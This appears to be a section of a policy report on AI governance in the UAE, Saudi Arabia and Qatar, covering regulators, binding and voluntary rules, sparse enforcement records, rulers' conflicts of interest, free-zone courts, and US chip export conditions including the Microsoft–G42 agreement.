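In the Gulf monarchies, the ruler or a close relative often launches AI policy in person, whereas China's internet regulator usually needs other ministries to sign its AI rules. No elected legislature in these monarchies can refuse the policy. Saudi Arabia's king appoints the members of its Consultative Assembly, and the Federal National Council of the United Arab Emirates is mainly advisory. Qataris elected two thirds of their Shura Council for the first time in 2021, but a referendum in November 2024 restored the emir's right to appoint every member.

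### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers. Abu Dhabi's ruler is the country's president, and Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is its prime minister. In October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI. Al Olama's job was to spread the use of AI and did not include policing companies.

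Abu Dhabi's ruler issued a law in January 2024 that created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets the emirate's policy on AI research, investment and infrastructure. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. He also chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. The law placed no safety duties on developers.

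In mid-2024 the UAE's federal government published a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. Its 12 principles include safety, privacy and human oversight, but the charter is not binding and has no penalties. No Emirati law seems to address severe risks from frontier models, but G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, signed voluntary commitments on those risks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. G42 published its own safety framework in February 2025.

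In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data under Al Olama. It reports to the Cabinet and takes over the work of the AI Office, the Emirates Data Office and the telecoms regulator's digital government arm, according to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*. Its tasks include drafting AI legislation and raising the AI sector's contribution to the economy.

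A binding federal rule followed in December 2026, but it covers only the government's own use of AI. Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* describes a decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI in decisions without amendments to each body's own statute. AI systems may make recommendations but may not exercise an official's discretion. Federal bodies must assess the risks and tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them. People keep their existing rights to object and appeal. The Cabinet writes the detailed rules and can set different ones for each body. It also plans to offer all users of government services an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027.

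### The Dubai financial centre's Regulation 10

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own civil and commercial law, has the UAE's most detailed binding rule on AI in the private sector. The centre announced the rule, Regulation 10, on 7 September 2023, six days after it took effect (Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023)).

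Regulation 10 covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. Responsibility falls mainly on the deployer, the person or company that authorises the system or benefits from it. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Companies must tell users, at first use, that a system processes their data without direct human instruction, for what purposes and within what limits.
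- They must keep a register of how they use such systems and who receives the data.
- They must be able to show that the system calls in a human when its results may be unfair or discriminatory.
- High-risk processing brings further conditions, which involve certification and an Autonomous Systems Officer, a specialist much like a data protection officer.

The centre's data protection commissioner had not issued the certification requirements by January 2026, more than two years after the rule took effect. The centre planned to begin enforcement early that year, according to Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*. By the summer it had proposed amendments, and the comment period closed on 18 July. The amendments would add safety to the rule's design principles and let the commissioner accept certificates from outside schemes (Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy*).

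### Saudi Arabia

King Salman created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in August 2019. The order, reproduced in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*, links the authority directly to the prime minister, who appoints its board, and makes the deputy prime minister its chairman. At the time, the king was prime minister and his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, was deputy prime minister, as SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) records. The crown prince has been prime minister since 2022 and still chairs the board, so SDAIA now reports to the same person who chairs it.

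Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) calls SDAIA an "independent governmental entity". "Independent" can only mean separate from the ministries here, because SDAIA's first board included the interior and finance ministers and the heads of general intelligence and state security, according to Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019).

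SDAIA issued AI ethics principles in September 2023 that cover seven subjects, including fairness, reliability and accountability. The principles are voluntary, and SDAIA awards badges to organisations that follow them. In July 2026 it launched an AI risk management framework as a "national reference" for public and private bodies (Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026)). In late September, Elshaeri's *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (2026) reported what appears to be the same framework as a new launch, and described it as a common method for identifying and treating AI risks. In November the government issued principles for the media that call for disclosure of synthetic content (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026)).

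The main binding rules that apply to AI companies in Saudi Arabia come from the Personal Data Protection Law, issued by royal decree in 2021. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) wrote the procedures for the committees that judge most violations. The committees can impose fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and double that for repeat offences (Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026)).

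Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law aims to attract foreign data centres. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission published it on 14 April 2025. It would create three types of hub, some of them "data embassies", where a foreign country's law would govern the data (Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025)). A guest country alone would run the first type, the private hub (DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025)). The draft would determine which countries' courts and police can access the data, but it is hardly a safety rule.

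### Qatar

Qatar has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its Cabinet set up an AI committee in 2021 to carry out a national strategy, and its cybersecurity agency has published non-binding guidelines on using AI securely. The central bank went further in September 2024, issuing an AI guideline that requires the financial companies it licenses to get its approval for high-risk systems.

### What binds whom

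| Measure | Binding? | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law creating Abu Dhabi's AI council, 2024 | Yes, but no duties on developers | Not applicable |
| UAE AI charter, 2024 | No | Nobody |
| UAE decree-law on government AI, 2026 | Yes, on federal bodies | Cabinet and the bodies themselves |
| DIFC Regulation 10, 2023 | Yes, on companies under the zone's law | The zone's data protection commissioner |
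| Saudi ethics principles, 2023 | No | Nobody |
| Saudi risk framework, 2026 | Apparently not | Nobody |
| Saudi data protection law, 2021 | Yes | SDAIA |
| Saudi Global AI Hub Law | Still a draft | Nobody yet |
| Qatari central bank guideline, 2024 | Yes, on licensed financial companies | Central bank |

### Published enforcement

Only one published penalty in the three countries clearly concerns AI. In September 2025 the Saudi Authority for Intellectual Property fined a man 9,000 riyals ($2,400) for altering a personal photograph with AI and using it without the copyright holder's permission (Saudi Gazette's *SR9000 fine for copyright infringement using AI* (2025)). The case rested on an ordinary copyright statute written long before generative AI (the IPKat's *Adapting the old to the bold* (2025)). A new Saudi copyright law has since raised the maximum fine from 250,000 riyals to 1 million,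 according to Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia copyright law 2026*. The authority opens such cases when the injured party complains. Copyright holders have a reason to complain, but few people would know that an unsafe model had put them at risk.

The other published actions come from data protection regulators.

| Regulator | Published action | Concerned AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDAIA's committees, 2025 | 48 decisions, with penalties | Not stated |
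| DIFC commissioner, 2021–2022 | 187 fines, of which 184 were for failing to file or renew a notification | None mentioned, and all before Regulation 10 |
| Qatar's National Data Privacy Office, December 2024 to April 2025 | Three orders to improve | No |

These figures come from the Saudi newspaper Okaz, DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* and Baker McKenzie's *Data Protection Enforcement Update Qatar*. The 48 Saudi decisions, which covered unlawful disclosure, poor security and unwanted marketing messages, suggest that a regulator close to the ruler will punish a fairly large number of companies. But SDAIA didn't name the companies or give the penalty amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it penalised a state-owned company or whether any of the cases involved AI.

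The lack of AI cases means something different for each rule. Nobody can break a voluntary charter, so the lack of cases under it is no evidence of lax officials. Regulation 10 produced no known penalties before 2026 because the centre had not yet begun to enforce it. The centre does not routinely publish its fines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024), so the commissioner could have penalised several companies in private since then, or none.

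Victims and journalists are also less likely than those in Europe to report AI failures. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to publish material online that is meant to damage the state's reputation. Someone who discovers a failure in a government AI system therefore has good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety.

### One circle as promoter, owner and regulator

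Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He also chairs the emirate's leading AI company and MGX, its AI investment fund. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs the Cabinet, SDAIA, the sovereign wealth fund and Humain, the AI company the fund set up in May 2025. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) calls SDAIA the country's most important regulator for data and AI, and lists AI development as part of its mandate. SDAIA also runs government cloud services and holds the national data, which makes it one of the largest organisations subject to the law it enforces.

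The problem extends to ministers. Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, chairs the commission that drafted the Global AI Hub Law. In September 2026 he was in Silicon Valley, discussing AI infrastructure and investment with OpenAI, Dell and venture capital firms (Al-Kinani 2026, *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem*).

Common ownership probably makes safety easier to impose when the danger threatens the rulers themselves, as a large cyberattack might. If G42 trained a dangerous model, its chairman could stop the work the same day, without an investigation or a court. The case for common ownership is much weaker when the harm falls on migrant workers under surveillance or on a competitor, because an order to stop would cost the owner money and protect people who have no way to demand that protection.

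The European Commission has a milder version of this conflict of interest, since commissioners do not own the companies they supervise. No published record shows a Gulf authority penalising an AI company that belongs to the ruling family's circle. One such penalty would be better evidence that the rules are enforced evenly than hundreds of fines for late paperwork.

### Free-zone courts

A ruler who faces no domestic checks can make a promise more credible by handing some decisions to outsiders. Dubai did this for business disputes through the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre, which work in English, apply common law, and employ judges who made their careers in countries such as England and Singapore. The financial centres in Abu Dhabi and Qatar have similar courts.

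These courts could make AI rules more credible because a company or a customer can go to a judge who is not seeking promotion in the ruler's government. Amendments in 2025 strengthened this check in Dubai. Before then, people whose data a company had misused had to complain to the zone's commissioner and could go to court only if he declined to act, according to Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*. Now they can sue directly, which helps if the commissioner is reluctant to act. The centre calls the commissioner's office independent, but the centre's president, who is a son of Dubai's ruler, appoints him.

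However, the courts' reach is narrow. The zone's data law covers companies in the zone and outsiders with a stable relationship to the zone. It does not govern the police, Abu Dhabi's AI companies or most people's dealings with the state. Federal criminal law also applies inside the zone.

A ruler can also redesign what he created. In September 2021 Dubai's ruler issued a decree that abolished the body behind the DIFC's arbitration centre, a joint venture with the London Court of International Arbitration, and transferred its work to another Dubai institution. Contracts across the region named the old centre, and lawyers had no warning. The ruler did not touch the courts, and he has good reason not to, since the zone depends on its reputation. The protection therefore rests on reputation, as the kings' credit did in North and Weingast's account.

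The Saudi hub law would go further, because the judges would belong to another state. It would protect the guest country's data from Saudi officials but do very little for Saudi users of an unsafe system.

### American chips and the Microsoft deal

Since late 2023, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Licensing gives Washington more leverage than a one-off treaty would, because chips become outdated and a country that wants to keep up needs new approvals. This pressure worked on the Emirati AI company G42, which sold its holdings in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese equipment around the turn of 2024.

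In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and Emirati governments, in which G42 accepted conditions on security, trade law and responsible use of AI. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not need an Emirati court and could pursue G42's assets in other countries. On paper, the agreement restrains Abu Dhabi's leading AI company more strongly than anything in Emirati law.

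Only Microsoft can enforce the agreement, which is a weakness because Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells it computing services, so a penalty would damage its own investment. An Emirati harmed by a G42 system could not bring a claim under it, and the full text is not public. Washington's conditions also serve American security. They are meant to keep chips and model weights away from China, which serves frontier safety by preventing theft but leaves out most other harms.

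US conditions on chip exports can also change with the administration, so a Gulf ruler who dislikes them may gain by waiting. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping how many advanced chips most countries could import, including the three Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a vast AI campus that G42 would build. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

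The American side has a conflict of interest too. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. The White House has denied that the family's business affects policy. Still, an outside enforcer restrains a ruler less if people suspect that the ruler can do business with it.

The US government cannot easily take back chips once they are running in a Gulf data centre. It can refuse replacements, software support and repairs, but these measures take time to have an effect.

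### Investors who can leave

Foreign companies bring money, chips and engineers that Gulf AI programmes need, and they could take future projects elsewhere if a ruler broke his word. This threat is strongest before they build, because a data centre can't be moved once a company has paid for it. Companies that invest in stages keep some bargaining power.

Investors seem to come back quickly. In October 2018 many Western executives stayed away from a Riyadh investment conference after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but a good number returned the next year.

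The promises investors want governments to keep are mainly about property, contracts and access to data, and investors may prefer weaker safety rules. Saudi Arabia's data protection law was due to take effect in March 2022, but the government postponed it twice and in 2023 relaxed its limits on sending data abroad, a change of the kind foreign companies tend to like. Full compliance became compulsory only in September 2024, three years after the decree, which is almost as long as the EU took to adopt its AI Act.

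### Mergers, delays and projects cut back

Emirati institutions have changed more than the people who run them. The June 2026 merger abolished the AI Office, but Al Olama, who had led AI policy for almost nine years, took charge of its successor. The merger also put privacy enforcement at risk, because the authority now responsible for the 2021 federal data protection law is also meant to speed up the use of AI. The Emirates Data Office was supposed to enforce the law, but by late 2025 the government had still not issued the detailed regulations the law needs to work.

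Saudi Arabia has kept SDAIA as the regulator for its data protection law. SDAIA was to supervise the law for at least its first two years, after which the government would consider transferring the role (Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). The role would probably have gone to the National Data Management Office, which is part of SDAIA, so supervision would have stayed within SDAIA.

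Personal sponsorship has not protected large projects from revision. The Saudi crown prince announced The Line, a city that was to run on AI, in January 2021. In April 2024 press reports put its expected population in 2030 at fewer than 300,000, down from 1.5 million. He was still in power and still backed the project, but money had become tighter. A safety programme costs far less than a city, so it is less exposed to budget cuts, but it also has fewer contractors to lobby for it.

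The Global AI Hub Law has stalled, though no one has announced its end. Comments on the draft closed on 14 May 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub* (2025)). In June 2026, the Across Africa News blog post *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review, and no final text seems to have appeared since. The Saudi Cabinet, chaired by the crown prince, could probably adopt a law as quickly as Vietnam did, and it approved the statute of a Riyadh centre for AI ethics in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026)). But data embassies also need foreign governments willing to sign agreements, and a royal decree cannot make them sign.
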